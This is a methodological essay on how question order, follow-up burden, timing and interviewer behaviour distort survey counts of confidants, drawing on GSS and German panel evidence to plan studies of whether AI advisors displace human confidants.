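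A hypothetical woman discusses important matters with her husband, an old friend, a colleague who understands pensions and a neighbour who is a nurse. After a year of asking a chatbot about pensions and blood pressure, she names only her husband and the friend, so her measured network has halved. A survey that asked who she was closest to would have recorded two names both times and found no displacement. Both surveys would be accurate, but a headline about the one on important matters could wrongly suggest that she is losing her friends, while a headline about the one on closeness would miss the end of two useful relationships.

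The count can also fall when no relationship has ended. Suppose the woman and her old friend mostly talked about problems at work, and she now takes those to the chatbot. They still have dinner every week, but they talk about films and the friend's children. She may not name the friend when asked with whom she discusses important matters. Brashears found that the role predicted support and the topic did not, which gives some reason to think the friend would still lend her money or help in a crisis. But those results compare different relationships at one time, and a friendship that loses its serious conversations might weaken later.

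People might also come to count fewer matters as "important". Someone who is used to settling budgets, rashes and difficult emails with a chatbot may stop thinking of these as matters to discuss with people. The remaining matters, such as a death in the family or the end of a marriage, may not come up in a given six months. More respondents would then resemble those in Bearman and Parigi's sample who had nothing to talk about, and the GSS would record them as having no confidants.

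There are limits to how far AI advisors could displace confidants. In about 8 percent of the conversations in Small's survey, respondents chose the person because the topic involved that person, for example because the two shared the costs of something. A couple deciding whether to move house can each consult a chatbot, but they still have to talk to each other. If Brashears is right that many matters are important only because they concern people we care about, AI can't easily take over those discussions either.

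A count of names alone does not show whether a respondent has lost a friend or no longer discusses a particular topic. Marsden and colleagues recommend asking what respondents discuss with each person, much as Burt proposed in 1984. A researcher who also asked how close respondents are to each person could see whether the woman had stopped naming a pensions expert or a friend. However, both questions would add to the follow-up questions that may have shortened people's lists in 2004.

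## How earlier questions, follow-up burden and timing change the answer

Earlier questions in a survey can change how people answer later ones. In a 1948 experiment that Stark and colleagues (2018) recount, 37 percent of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters, compared with 73 percent of those who were first asked about American reporters in Communist countries. The important matters question can be affected in the same way, and researchers have proposed three mechanisms for the 2004 GSS.

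A training effect occurs when respondents learn during an interview that some answers lead to more questions. A respondent who says yes to belonging to a church group gets a string of questions about it, and the same happens with a hobby club. The respondent soon realizes that each yes adds several minutes to the interview. When the interviewer asks for names, the respondent correctly guesses that each one will bring more questions, and gives one name instead of three or says there is nobody. This can happen even when the respondent isn't tired, and interviewers can also learn that fewer names mean fewer questions.

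Fatigue can shorten answers even when respondents have not learned to avoid follow-up questions. Recalling six months of conversations takes effort, and after an hour of questions a respondent may stop at the first name that comes to mind. Fatigue should therefore affect anyone who reaches the question late, including people who have had few follow-up questions.

Priming changes how respondents interpret the question. When an earlier question or a news story brings a topic to mind, they take "important matters" to be about that topic and name the people they discuss it with. According to Lee and Bearman, Bailey and Marsden found that people who had just answered questions about education tended to say their last important conversation was about education. Priming can also lengthen the list of names, since someone who has just been thinking about work or a club may remember people there.

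### The interview of 2004

Earlier questions, follow-up burden and timing could all have affected the answers in 2004. The interview lasted about 90 minutes, and the network questions came almost at the end, straight after a set of questions on voluntary organisations. According to Fischer, interviewers asked which types of organisation people belonged to and how many of each type. They then picked one organisation at random and asked for its name, address, telephone number and website, and for the name and telephone number of one of its leaders. Someone who had just been asked for all these details might well have hesitated to start naming friends.

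There is some direct evidence that people resented being asked for these details. Tom Smith of NORC found that the 41 respondents whom the GSS had wrongly recorded as naming nobody were disproportionately members of organisations who had refused to give them. Smith suspected that others had avoided the follow-up questions more politely, by answering "no one".

McPherson and colleagues had considered this in 2006 and thought the 1987 GSS ruled it out. That survey also asked about organisations before the network question, yet only 5.4 percent of respondents named nobody. Fischer replied that the 1987 battery asked only about types of organisation, not for addresses or phone numbers. The 1987 survey is an awkward comparison anyway because it asked follow-up questions about only three confidants, which, as McPherson and colleagues later acknowledged, affected how hard interviewers pressed for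 more names.

Fischer also found a problem for the training effect. People who belonged to no organisations had no follow-up questions about them, so the battery could not have taught them that "yes" is expensive. These are the shares who named nobody:

| Types of organisation the respondent belonged to | 1987 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 15.6% |
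| 3 | 1.9% | 19.5% |
| 4 or more | 2.8% | 14.9% |

The share rose by 25.5 percentage points among people with no memberships, more than in any other group. The relative increase was larger among people with four or more types of membership, whose share rose more than fivefold, while the share among people with no memberships roughly quadrupled. Training may have contributed to the rise among members, but it can hardly explain the whole increase across groups.

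Fischer does not discuss a weakness in this evidence. A respondent in a hurry in 2004 could deny having any memberships and then deny having any confidants, and would be counted among those with no memberships. If many did this, the 33.8 percent partly reflects a wish to finish the interview. Respondents who truly had no memberships had also sat through a long interview, so the table does not rule out fatigue.

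McPherson and colleagues measured fatigue by counting how many of the ten questions before the network question each respondent had left unanswered. Each missing answer raised the odds of naming nobody by about 50 percent, and someone with ten missing answers had more than 40 times the odds of someone with none. But only about a tenth of respondents had left any unanswered. The average number of missing answers rose from 0.08 in 1985 to 0.22 in 2004. By this estimate, that increase would raise a typical respondent's odds of naming nobody by about 6 percent, but the actual odds more than tripled. Missing answers are a crude measure of fatigue, though, since a tired person can answer every question quickly and badly.

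### The experiment in the 2010 GSS

Running both kinds of interview in the same year could settle part of this, and the GSS did so in 2010 with a split-ballot experiment, in which respondents randomly receive different versions of a question or question order. One version put the network questions midway through the interview, in a context like that of 1985. Another put them near the end, as in 2004. The middle two columns below show results from Marsden and colleagues, and the last column is the mean divided by the share who named anyone.

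| Version in 2010 | Named nobody | Mean network size | Names per person who named anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1985, midway | About 5% | 2.5 | About 2.6 |
| Like 2004, near the end | Over 20% | 2.1 | About 2.6 or slightly more |

The later version nearly reproduced the 22.6 percent of 2004, in a year without a presidential election. This is strong evidence that the questionnaire produced most of the zeros in 2004, and it leaves much less for a random technical fault to explain.

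The last column shows that people who named anybody gave lists of about the same length in both versions, so the difference between 2.5 and 2.1 comes almost entirely from how many people named nobody. But shorter lists among people who named someone accounted for about half of the fall between 1985 and 2004, and this experiment does not explain them. Even in the version resembling 1985, these people gave about 2.6 names, compared with 3.3 in 1985. Marsden and colleagues conclude that networks may have shrunk somewhat, though not because more people have no one to talk to.

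The comparison with 1985 is weaker than the comparison between versions, because the people in the experiment seem to have been experienced respondents. NORC lists the 2010 network questions under a code that appears to mean the third interview of people who joined in 2006. NORC's *GSSNEWS 2011* (2011) reports 1,276 interviews for that group, close to the 1,272 in Lee and Bearman's network data. If these are the same people, they had already taken the GSS twice and knew what it was like, unlike anyone in the 1985 sample.

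The two versions also differed in position and context, so these results can't separate training from fatigue. Paik and Sanchagrin found larger differences between interviewers in the versions where training and fatigue were more likely. Pooling the versions gives a figure that describes neither. In Lee and Bearman's table, 13 percent of the 2010 respondents named nobody, but that figure is largely an average over different questionnaires rather than a finding about Americans.

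### An online experiment with a different result

In a survey experiment run in 2010 and published in 2011, Brashears varied whether a long set of questions about organisations, with follow-ups, came before the name generator. According to Lee and Bearman, the order affected network size but not the share of people who named nobody. They cite the experiment as evidence that earlier questions can lead people to give more names by reminding them of places where they know people.

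This is nearly the opposite of the GSS result, where the share naming nobody changed but the length of the lists did not. One likely reason is that Brashears's respondents answered online. They had no interviewer who could learn shortcuts, and they had not just spent more than an hour talking to a stranger. Brashears's estimates were close to those from the GSS version resembling 1985, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Much of the fall in network size since 1985 remained unexplained after allowing for order effects.

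Because the experiments conflict, a team studying AI can't check for order effects just by looking for too many people who name nobody. The same questions might lead some people to give no names in a long interview and remind others of extra names in a web survey.

### Priming by an election

Lee and Bearman argue that the important influence in 2004 came from outside the questionnaire. Fischer had briefly raised a similar possibility, placing the interviews in "a spring full of heated discussion about war and presidential primaries". But Lee and Bearman report that the interviews ran from 18 August 2004 to 3 January 2005, so they began after the primaries, during the general election campaign. In the other years it asked the network question, the GSS did so in spring or summer.

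Their explanation, that respondents took "important matters" to mean politics, has some experimental support. In a 2006 telephone survey, respondents randomly assigned to questions about government and elections named 2.14 people on average, while those asked about important matters named 2.74. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.052).

To look for the effect in the 2004 data, Lee and Bearman estimated average network size for each day of the survey and fitted a change-point model. This model divides a series into stretches, each with its own average, and estimates the probability that a new stretch begins on each day. The probability was highest on 28 September, two days before the first debate between George W. Bush and John Kerry, which more than 62 million people watched. Network size fell as the debate approached and rose again afterwards. When Lee and Bearman shuffled the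 interview dates at random 1,000 times, the real pattern was usually stronger than all but a few percent of the shuffled ones. The dip was sharper among people who were very interested in politics or often discussed it.

So the timing of an interview probably did affect the answers, but the effect appears small. In the change-point model's plotted results, average network size varies only between about 2.00 and 2.07. That may understate the dip, because only about 15 people a day took part before the election and the method pulls noisy daily averages towards the overall one. But the total fall since 1985 is about 0.8 names, and the averages on either side of the dip were also far below the 1985 level. Lee and Bearman attribute those low averages to the campaign season as a whole. Interviews from late November and December, when politics had receded, would be a natural test, but by then the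 survey was completing only about five a day.

Lee and Bearman's other main evidence is a comparison between people who lean towards a party and independents, who might be expected to avoid political talk in a polarised year. Their model allows for the surplus of people who named no one and for differences in characteristics such as age and education. Converted to percentages, its estimates imply that independents named 42 percent fewer people in 2004 than in 1985, and partisans 22 percent fewer. The gap between the two groups was larger in 2004 than in any other survey they examined.

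Independents made up only about one in seven of the respondents in this comparison. If their networks had shrunk no more than partisans' did, the overall fall would have been about a tenth smaller. Among partisans, network size was about the same in 2004 as in 2010. The questionnaires also differed between years, and independents may have had less patience with the battery of questions about organisations. The debate analysis avoids this problem because it compares people who had the same interview on different dates.

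Reilly and Belk (2023), in *Political and Social Discussion Network Survey Items Are Not Interchangeable*, cast doubt on Lee and Bearman's mechanism. In a nationally representative survey in 2020, they randomly assigned 842 people to be asked how many friends and relatives they regularly talked to about either politics or important matters in their lives. The averages were 4.3 for politics and 4.0 for important matters, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with the most interest in politics reported more discussion partners for politics than for important matters, while those with the least interest reported fewer. That mechanism requires political framing to shorten the lists of interested people in particular, since those were the people whose networks dipped around the debate.

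The disagreement is somewhat indirect, because Reilly and Belk asked for a number rather than names, and the words "in your life" may have steered people away from politics. Still, the number of discussion partners for important matters hardly varied with political interest, which suggests that people did not treat the question as political even in an election year.

Lee and Bearman (2020), in *Political isolation in America*, found further support for their account in a survey of 1,055 Americans during the 2016 campaign. Respondents often framed important matters as political, and they named an average of 1.4 people, fewer than in any of 11 earlier national datasets. But Lee, Lee and Hartmann's online surveys found averages of only 1.62 to 1.68 between 2020 and 2022, mostly outside any presidential campaign, so something other than the election may explain part of the low 2016 figure.

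### How question order could create a link between AI and isolation

Asking survey respondents about AI before asking about confidants can create a false gap in reported confidants between AI users and non-users, and the gap can even grow steadily with use.

Suppose a survey first asks which AI systems people have used for advice or support in the past month. Each system a respondent mentions leads to eight follow-up questions about how often they used it, what for, and how they felt afterwards. Non-users skip these and go straight to the name generator. Assume that AI has had no effect on anyone's relationships, and that every group would name 2.5 confidants on average if the survey asked for names first. Assume also that each AI system reported leads a further 8 percent of people to say they have no confidants, to avoid another round of questions.

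| AI systems reported | Follow-up questions before the name generator | Average if asked for names first | Average recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 24 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Because the number of follow-up questions rises in exact step with AI use, adjusting for age, education or loneliness would not remove the false link between AI use and fewer confidants, and a larger sample would only make it look more certain. Someone who saw only the first and last columns would probably be convinced by the link, since the number of confidants falls steadily as AI use increases and researchers often take a dose-response pattern like this as a sign of cause and effect.

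Priming could bias the same survey in either direction. Earlier questions about using AI for health or money might lead users to interpret "important matters" as the practical problems they take to a chatbot, and so name fewer people. The same questions might instead remind users of people they also told about those problems, such as a sister, which could hide real displacement.

### Repairing the order and the burden

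The simplest fix is to avoid mentioning AI, even in the invitation or introduction, until respondents have named their confidants. Describing the survey as a study of AI and relationships primes them before the first question.

But putting the whole network section first would create a new problem. In a GSS-style interview, each name brings more follow-up questions. If respondents learn from this to say no, those with many confidants will under-report their AI use, and people with fewer confidants will again seem to use AI more. It is better to collect the names, ask a few short questions about AI use, and then return to the follow-up questions about both the confidants and the AI use. By the time respondents discover that their answers lead to more questions, they can't change them to save time.

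A study should also randomise the question order for at least part of its sample. In the invented survey, people who gave names first would average 2.5 confidants whatever their AI use, while those who answered the AI questions first would show the false decline. If people who used three systems had really lost 0.3 confidants, those in the names-first group would average 2.2, against 2.5 for non-users. There are good reasons to ask for names first, so most respondents could get that order and a random minority the reverse. Comparing the two groups would show how far to distrust other surveys that asked about AI first.

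Studies with several name generators also need to randomise the order of the generators. Pustejovsky and Spillane (2009), in *Question-Order Effects in Social Network Name Generators*, identified ways that question order could affect such surveys and tested them in an online split-ballot experiment. For example, a question about emotional support could change how people understand a later one about important matters.

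Users and non-users should also face the same number of follow-up questions. Non-users could answer eight questions about the last time they searched the web for advice, or everyone could answer eight questions about the last time they needed advice from any source. Similarly, someone who names no confidants could get questions about their neighbourhood or daily routine that take as long as those about two or three confidants, so that naming nobody doesn't shorten the interview. This is especially important in a study that interviews the same people repeatedly, because in the second round they will remember that giving names led to more questions in the first.

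The same number of follow-up questions can be more of a burden on one topic than on another. Questions about what someone told a chatbot late at night are more intrusive than questions about a web search, so a pilot study should compare how long each set takes and how often people refuse to answer. The main survey should record how many questions each respondent answered, and how many minutes passed, before the name generator.

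### Spreading the interviews and logging the news

News about AI could distort a survey in the way Lee and Bearman think the debate did in 2004. After a widely reported lawsuit over a chatbot's advice, some users might be reluctant to admit confiding in one, while other people might start to consider AI an important matter and name the colleagues they argue with about it. Interviewing users and non-users in the same weeks removes any effect that is the same for both groups, but not one that is stronger among users. The dip in 2004 was sharper among politically interested people, which suggests that news has more effect on people who follow the subject.

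A study can reduce the risk by spreading its interviews over several months, so that no single story affects most of them. It should divide the sample into random batches and start a new one each week. Otherwise the people who answer in the last weeks will mostly be those who were hard to reach, and the answers could change because the respondents did. Later rounds should run at the same time of year and avoid presidential campaigns, or at least include interviews from well outside them. Every week also needs enough interviews. The 2004 survey had only five a day after the election, too few for a good comparison with September.

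The team should keep a dated log of major AI news, such as prominent court cases, large outages and new products, together with a measure of public attention. Lee and Bearman measured attention to the candidates with Google search volumes, which peaked the day after the election and had their next highest peak the day after the first debate. The team needs to fix the rules for which events enter the log before anyone looks at the network data, because there is AI news nearly every week and someone who has already seen a dip will always find an event to explain it.

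## How interviewers change the number of people named

An interviewer effect is a difference in answers that comes from who conducted the interview, and questions that ask for a list of names are unusually prone to it. A GSS interviewer goes through the questionnaire many times, while each respondent goes through it only once, and the interviewer soon learns which answers make it longer.

Some of the differences between interviewers are innocent. GSS interviewers are supposed to ask once for more names, but one may rush through the probe while another waits and then asks a second time. If a respondent asks what counts as a good friend, one interviewer may define it broadly and another narrowly. Marsden (2001), in *Interviewer Effects in Measuring Network Size Using a Single Name Generator*, cites research on telephone surveys in which interviewers affected how many things people listed more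 than what kinds of things they listed.

Interviewers can also shorten the interview on purpose by entering "none", which skips all the follow-up questions. A survey agency can catch a wholly invented interview by phoning the respondent afterwards, but a respondent who never heard a question won't notice that it is missing.

### How much of the variation lies between interviewers

The usual model splits the number of names into three parts:

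y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + v<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here y<sub>ij</sub> is the number of names that interviewer *i* records for respondent *j*, and μ is the overall average. The term v<sub>i</sub> is how far interviewer *i*'s lists tend to run above or below that average, and e<sub>ij</sub> covers everything else that makes respondents' lists differ. If σ²<sub>v</sub> and σ²<sub>e</sub> are the variances of the last two terms, the intraclass correlation is

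ρ = σ²<sub>v</sub> / (σ²<sub>v</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>),

which is the share of the variance in answers that lies between interviewers.

Marsden fitted this model to the 1998 GSS, in which 193 interviewers asked 1,445 people to name their good friends other than a spouse. The variance was 0.502 between interviewers and 2.771 within them, so ρ = 0.502 / (0.502 + 2.771) = 0.153. That is very high for a survey question. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) puts the median in most research below 0.02. The important matters question seems no better, since Straits found a correlation of 0.17 when student interviewers asked it of other students.

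Three of the 1998 interviewers recorded no friends for any respondent, and another recorded more than five for every respondent. Some of these interviewers had only a few respondents, so Marsden also calculated averages adjusted towards the overall mean, most strongly for interviewers with few interviews. The adjusted averages still ranged from 1.8 to 4.5 names. The interviewer at the 25th percentile averaged 3.0 names and the one at the 75th averaged 3.7, a gap almost as large as the disputed fall of 0.86 names between 1985 and 2004.

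Respondents who share an interviewer also share that interviewer's habits, so each extra interview by the same person adds less information. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance of an average. With *m* interviews per interviewer, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In 1998 *m* was just under 7.5, so the design effect was 1 + 6.5 × 0.153, or about 2. The 1,445 interviews therefore estimated average network size about as precisely as 725 would have without interviewer effects. Even 725 is too high, because the formula assumes equal caseloads and the real ones ranged from 1 to 38. The average interview was between sixth and seventh in its interviewer's sequence, which implies that a typical respondent's interviewer had about 12 respondents. Using 12 for *m* raises the design effect to about 2.7 and lowers the equivalent number of interviews to roughly 540.

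Larger caseloads quickly make this worse. The table shows how many independent interviews 1,500 real ones would be worth:

| Intraclass correlation | 7.5 interviews per interviewer | 25 per interviewer | 50 per interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,330 | 1,010 | 760 |
| 0.05 | 1,130 | 680 | 430 |
| 0.15 | 760 | 330 | 180 |
| 0.30 | 510 | 180 | 100 |

These losses affect averages, and therefore trends over time. They can affect a comparison between AI users and non-users much less, provided that every interviewer talks to both. An interviewer who gets an extra name from everyone adds it to both groups, so the difference between them stays the same. But if most users live in neighbourhoods that a few interviewers cover, those interviewers' habits can look like an effect of AI.

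### Interviewers or the places they work

Differences in how many names interviewers record don't prove that the interviewers caused them. Most GSS interviewers work in a single area, and NORC tries to match their race to the area's population. An interviewer in a sociable town will collect longer lists without doing anything unusual.

Marsden could check this because most of the same interviewers also worked on a second random sample in the 1998 GSS. Two thirds of those respondents simply stated how many good friends they had. This question leaves an interviewer much less to do, and the intraclass correlation was only 0.04 to 0.05. If people in some interviewers' areas had far more friends than people in others, the simple count should have varied more between interviewers too. Adjusting the lists for each interviewer's results on the simple count removed only about a tenth of the variance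 between interviewers.

Adjusting further for respondents' education, health, race, churchgoing and other characteristics, and for their cooperativeness, lowered the correlation to 0.127. The adjustment for cooperativeness may remove part of the interviewers' own effect, because they rated it after the interview, and a bored interviewer may well produce both an unfriendly respondent and a short list. None of the interviewer characteristics that Marsden tested, including age and experience, predicted the number of names, so an agency probably can't solve the problem by hiring a particular type of person.

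Other studies have found larger effects. In 1998, Van Tilburg reported a correlation of 0.215 among older Dutch people who answered seven name generators about different parts of their lives, from the household to voluntary groups, and it was still about 0.15 after many adjustments. As Marsden had expected, interviewers made less difference to the single GSS question than to this long instrument, but only modestly. Brüderl and colleagues (2013) found a correlation of 0.40 in a German survey, the highest that Josten and Trappmann (2016), in *Interviewer Effects on a Network-Size Filter Question*, came across. Brüderl's team looked at which interviewers contributed most to the correlation and sorted them into diligent, normal and fraudulent. They inferred fraud from patterns in the data, but an honest interviewer who dislikes probing could leave a similar pattern.

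### A German panel that added follow-up questions

Josten and Trappmann had better evidence of deliberate shortcuts by interviewers. They studied PASS, a yearly German panel survey on work and social security, in which interviewers questioned some people by phone and others face to face in the same 300 areas. Interviewers asked whether people had close friends or relatives outside the household and, if so, how many. The first two years had no follow-up questions. The third year had five about each of the three closest contacts, so interviewers who recorded three or more contacts had to ask 15 extra questions.

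The same agency employed both groups of interviewers but treated them differently:

| | Phone | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | By the hour | Per completed interview |
| Supervision | Frequent monitoring in a call centre | Little, mostly checks that the interview took place |
| Fewer than three contacts, year 2 | 13.6% | 28.7% |
| Fewer than three contacts, year 3 | 14.1% | 40.2% |
| Intraclass correlation, year 3 | 0.045 | 0.305 |

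Only the face-to-face interviewers could raise their hourly earnings by recording fewer contacts, and only their counts fell. Phone respondents were asked the same new questions, so the fall is unlikely to be a reaction by respondents. The fall also appears among people who took part in both years. With no more than three contacts counted per person, the average stayed at about 2.75 for those interviewed by phone both times but dropped from 2.46 to 2.19 for those who had the same face-to-face interviewer both times. In the fourth year the survey dropped the follow-up questions and average network size rose again, so the averages taken at face value would suggest that Germans lost friends and then quickly found new ones.

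Geography doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Josten and Trappmann adjusted the face-to-face results for the average network size that phone interviewers had found in the same area, the intraclass correlation stayed at 0.305. That figure is for whether a respondent named at least three contacts, the point after which naming more people added no follow-up questions. For the full count, the correlation was 0.16, almost the same as in the 1998 GSS, so the interviewer effect was not necessarily twice as large in Germany as in the United States.

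Shortcuts are only part of the explanation. The correlation among face-to-face interviewers was already 0.158 in the first year and 0.203 in the second, when a low count saved no time. Looser probing by unsupervised interviewers could explain much of that. People without a listed phone number, whom the agency had to visit, may also have had fewer friends. And because the phone interviewers were both paid by the hour and closely supervised, the study can't show which of the two kept them from taking shortcuts. Josten and Trappmann mention an experiment by Kreuter and colleagues that varied only the pay of phone interviewers and found no effect on answers to questions of this kind, perhaps because monitoring was already enough.

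They had also expected face-to-face interviewers to record fewer contacts as the year's fieldwork went on, but found no convincing trend. They suggest that the shortcut may be so obvious that interviewers discover it almost at once. If so, a survey team can't use each interviewer's early interviews as a clean baseline for later ones.

### Noise and bias

When some interviewers collect longer lists than others, the average becomes noisier, and employing more interviewers reduces that noise. Adding interviewers does not correct the bias that arises when most of them err in the same direction. The intraclass correlation (ρ) measures only differences between interviewers, so it does not capture errors they share. If every interviewer left one name off every list, the average would be one name too low, but ρ would be unchanged.

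When only some interviewers deliberately take shortcuts, the number of people named varies more between interviewers and the average falls, because shortcuts always shorten the list. In the abstract that Lewis reprinted, Paik and Sanchagrin (2013) report that surveys with larger interviewer effects also tended to find smaller networks. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but differences in probing that lengthened some lists as much as they shortened others would not. The evidence is only suggestive, because it compares a limited number of surveys that also differed in other ways.

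### Did interviewers produce the zeros of 2004?

Paik and Sanchagrin argue that interviewers explain much of the 2004 result, because some of them "obtained highly improbable levels of social isolation". For example, if 8.1 percent of people have no confidants, as the corrected 1985 figure suggests, an interviewer with ten respondents should record five or more with none only about once in 1,600 times. Paik and Sanchagrin also compared the outlying interviewers with others in the same areas and, according to Josten and Trappmann, found no regional differences that could explain the outlying results.

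Lee and Bearman accept that some interviewers recorded too many isolated people but think it "highly unlikely that this actually matters", and refer readers to an online appendix. They call interviewer misconduct "easy to dispense with" as a main cause of the change.

A simple calculation suggests that a minority of interviewers could have produced the whole apparent rise in isolation between 1985 and 2004. Suppose that most interviewers in 2004 recorded 8.1 percent of their respondents as naming nobody, and that a minority who wanted to finish quickly recorded 80 percent. If that minority conducted one interview in five, the overall share would be 22.5 percent, almost the same as the 22.6 percent in the corrected data. Without their interviews, the share would be 8.1 percent, the same as in 1985.

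However, given how much network size varied in 2004, such a sharp split would produce an intraclass correlation of about 0.19 even if the interviewers within each group were all alike. They would surely differ too, and in 1998 the correlation from all sources was already 0.153. The highest value that Paik and Sanchagrin found in any survey was 0.22, which leaves little room for differences within the groups on top of the split. Interviewers could therefore have produced a substantial part of the extra zeros, but probably not all of them.

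The 2010 experiment fits this reading, because interviewers differed more in the versions that gave them more reason to hurry. Lee and Bearman reject misconduct, fatigue and training as explanations one at a time, but these causes can work together. A long questionnaire gives everyone a reason to want fewer names, and some interviewers act on that reason more than others.

The objection to the interviewer explanation is stronger for the shorter lists among people who named someone, which account for about half of the fall in average network size. Wrongly entering "none" for some respondents doesn't shorten the lists of the others. Interviewers could have recorded one name where a respondent gave three, but in the 2010 experiment people who named anyone gave lists of about the same length in both versions. Paik and Sanchagrin call the reported shrinking of networks an artefact. The evidence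 on interviewers supports this for much of the rise in isolation, but less clearly for the decline in names among everyone else.

Differences between interviewers also complicate Lee and Bearman's own explanation, which relies on a dip in network size around the presidential debate. They checked that interviewers working around the debate resembled the others in age, sex, race and length of service. But in 1998, characteristics like these did not predict how many names an interviewer collected, so a few interviewers with short lists could have been busy in late September without the check detecting it. They also shuffled the interview dates one respondent at a time. If interviewers tend to work in bursts, this breaks up runs of short lists collected by the same interviewer and makes the real dip look more unusual than it is. Shuffling whole blocks of each interviewer's work would be a fairer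 test.

Dropping outlying interviewers can itself bias the results. Some of their respondents really have no confidants, and an honest interviewer with only three or four respondents can look suspicious by chance. A team that removes interviewers because they found too many isolated people will tend to find less isolation whether or not anyone cheated. It is safer to set the exclusion rule in advance, contact some of the respondents again, and publish the results with and without the suspect interviews.

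### When the interview is about AI

People tend to give more respectable answers to an interviewer than on a form. They may be embarrassed to tell a stranger that they take their troubles to a chatbot, or that they have nobody to talk to. If some people hide both, the survey will miss cases in which AI use and isolation occur together. In the 1998 GSS, women conducted about 90 percent of the interviews, and the average interviewer was 52. A lonely man of 22 might find it easier to tell someone his own age about his chatbot, or to report it on a form.

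*Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes a national survey of drug use in which interviewers new to the project obtained more reports of marijuana and cocaine use than experienced ones. Experienced interviewers also persuaded more people to take part, and the additional participants may have included more people who didn't use drugs, although the researchers doubted that this explained the whole difference. Surveys of AI use could face the same ambiguity. An interviewer who records little AI use may be making users uncomfortable, or may be good at recruiting people who have no interest in AI.

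Shortcuts could do more damage, since an interviewer can skip questions about AI as easily as questions about confidants. Suppose that half the population uses AI advisors, and that this has really reduced users' confidants from 3.0 to 2.5, while non-users still have 3.0. Suppose also that one fifth of the interviews come from interviewers who record everyone as using no AI and having no confidants. Out of 100 respondents, the data would look like this:

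| Recorded as | Respondents | Average confidants recorded |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 40 | 2.5 |
| Non-users, honest interviewers | 40 | 3.0 |
| Non-users, other interviewers | 20 | 0 |
| All recorded non-users | 60 | 2.0 |

AI would seem to have increased its users' networks by half a confidant when it had actually reduced them by that amount. Josten and Trappmann found it reassuring that characteristics such as education and health predicted network size in much the same way for both kinds of interviewer. But interviewers can't skip questions by recording a different level of education, whereas they would be tempted to save time on the questions about both AI use and confidants.

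Collecting all the names before asking any follow-up questions doesn't stop interviewers from keeping the number of names low, because after a day's work they know that each name leads to more questions. Asking every respondent the same number of follow-up questions works better, because fewer names then no longer make the interview shorter.

An AI interviewer gains nothing from finishing early and can probe everyone in the same way, so in principle it could remove much of the variation between interviewers. The lists of names it collects might still be inaccurate. Olson and colleagues describe research that replaced interviewers with avatars using recorded human voices, and in 2020 they still considered it an open question whether virtual interviewers could keep the benefits of live ones while making fewer errors.

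If one AI system conducts every interview, researchers have no other interviewer to compare it with, so they can't estimate an intraclass correlation, and any bias in its probing affects all the answers. A software update halfway through fieldwork would be like replacing every interviewer at once. People who dislike AI may also refuse the interview, and people who confide in chatbots may be especially willing to tell one about it. Both would inflate the measured use of AI advisors. A study that uses AI interviewers should keep the same version throughout and randomly assign some respondents to human interviewers and others to a plain questionnaire.

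### Reducing the interviewer's influence

Training alone is unlikely to stop interviewers from affecting the number of people named. NORC trained its interviewers extensively and held them to high standards, but Marsden still found large differences between them.

Randomly assigning respondents to interviewers makes it possible to measure the problem properly, because differences between interviewers then can't reflect differences between neighbourhoods. Assignment in a call centre is nearly random, but *The anchoring method* gives the example of an interviewer who works day shifts and so reaches more older people. *Determinants of unit nonresponse in multi-mode data collection* points out that random assignment is expensive and hard to organise for home visits. A reasonable compromise is to send two interviewers to each area and divide the addresses between them at random. The team also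 needs a reliable record of who interviewed whom. For the 1998 GSS, Marsden had to get the record separately from NORC, and some of the identification numbers were missing or had digits swapped.

Paying interviewers by the hour removes their incentive to enter no names. Paying more for longer interviews is riskier because, as Josten and Trappmann warn, interviewers may drag them out if the premium is too generous. Hourly pay could cause a milder version of the same problem, so it works best with supervision. Josten and Trappmann recommend recording a considerable share of each interviewer's face-to-face interviews and contacting some respondents again. In a study of AI advisors, supervisors listening to the recordings should check in particular whether the interviewer reads out the name generator and the questions on AI use, and how many times they probe.

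The team has to monitor interviewers while they are still in the field, when it can retrain or replace them. Each week it could list, for every interviewer, the average number of confidants named, the share of respondents naming nobody, the share reporting AI use, and the minutes spent on these questions. Averages adjusted for small caseloads, like Marsden's, will prevent false alarms about someone with only three interviews. Statistics can't settle every case, though. Olson and colleagues mention a study that tested such warning signs on three interviewers known to have falsified data, with mixed results. Smaller caseloads also limit how much any one interviewer can distort the results.

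The most thorough remedy is to let respondents answer the questions about confidants and AI themselves. An interviewer can visit the home, explain the survey and then hand over a tablet. In 2001, Marsden suggested something similar for name generators but was unsure whether everyone in a household survey could manage it. Respondents can still take shortcuts, and without a probe some will stop after the first name or two. A team could therefore randomly assign a quarter of the sample to have the interviewer ask the questions aloud. If this reduces the number of people named more among AI users than among non-users, the measured gap in confidants between the two groups depends partly on whether an interviewer asks.

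## Telling false zeros from real isolation

A survey can record zero confidants because the respondent has none, because the respondent wants the interview to end, or because the interviewer is in a hurry. After NORC's correction, the 2004 General Social Survey had 356 zeros. In their 2009 exchange, Fischer and McPherson's team agreed that many of these were false, but disagreed about how many, and about whether Americans still had fewer confidants once the false zeros were removed. Their published counts are detailed enough to test both arguments.

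### Groups that should have almost no zeros

Fischer looked for zeros among people who were very unlikely to lack a confidant. Among respondents with a postgraduate degree, 1 of 90 named nobody in 1985, compared with 23 of 142 in 2004. The table shows this group and several others, including two based on interviewers' ratings of how cooperative respondents were. The last column gives the share of people with confidants whom the 2004 survey would have had to record as having none if nothing had really changed since 1985.

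| Group | Named nobody, 1985 | Named nobody, 2004 | Share wrongly recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 1.1% | 16.2% | 15% |
| Less than high school | 18.2% | 34.8% | 20% |
| Married | 6.6% | 22.2% | 17% |
| Never married | 6.7% | 28.7% | 24% |
| Friendly and interested | 6.0% | 23.7% | 19% |
| Restless, impatient or hostile | 32.1% | 57.5% | 37% |

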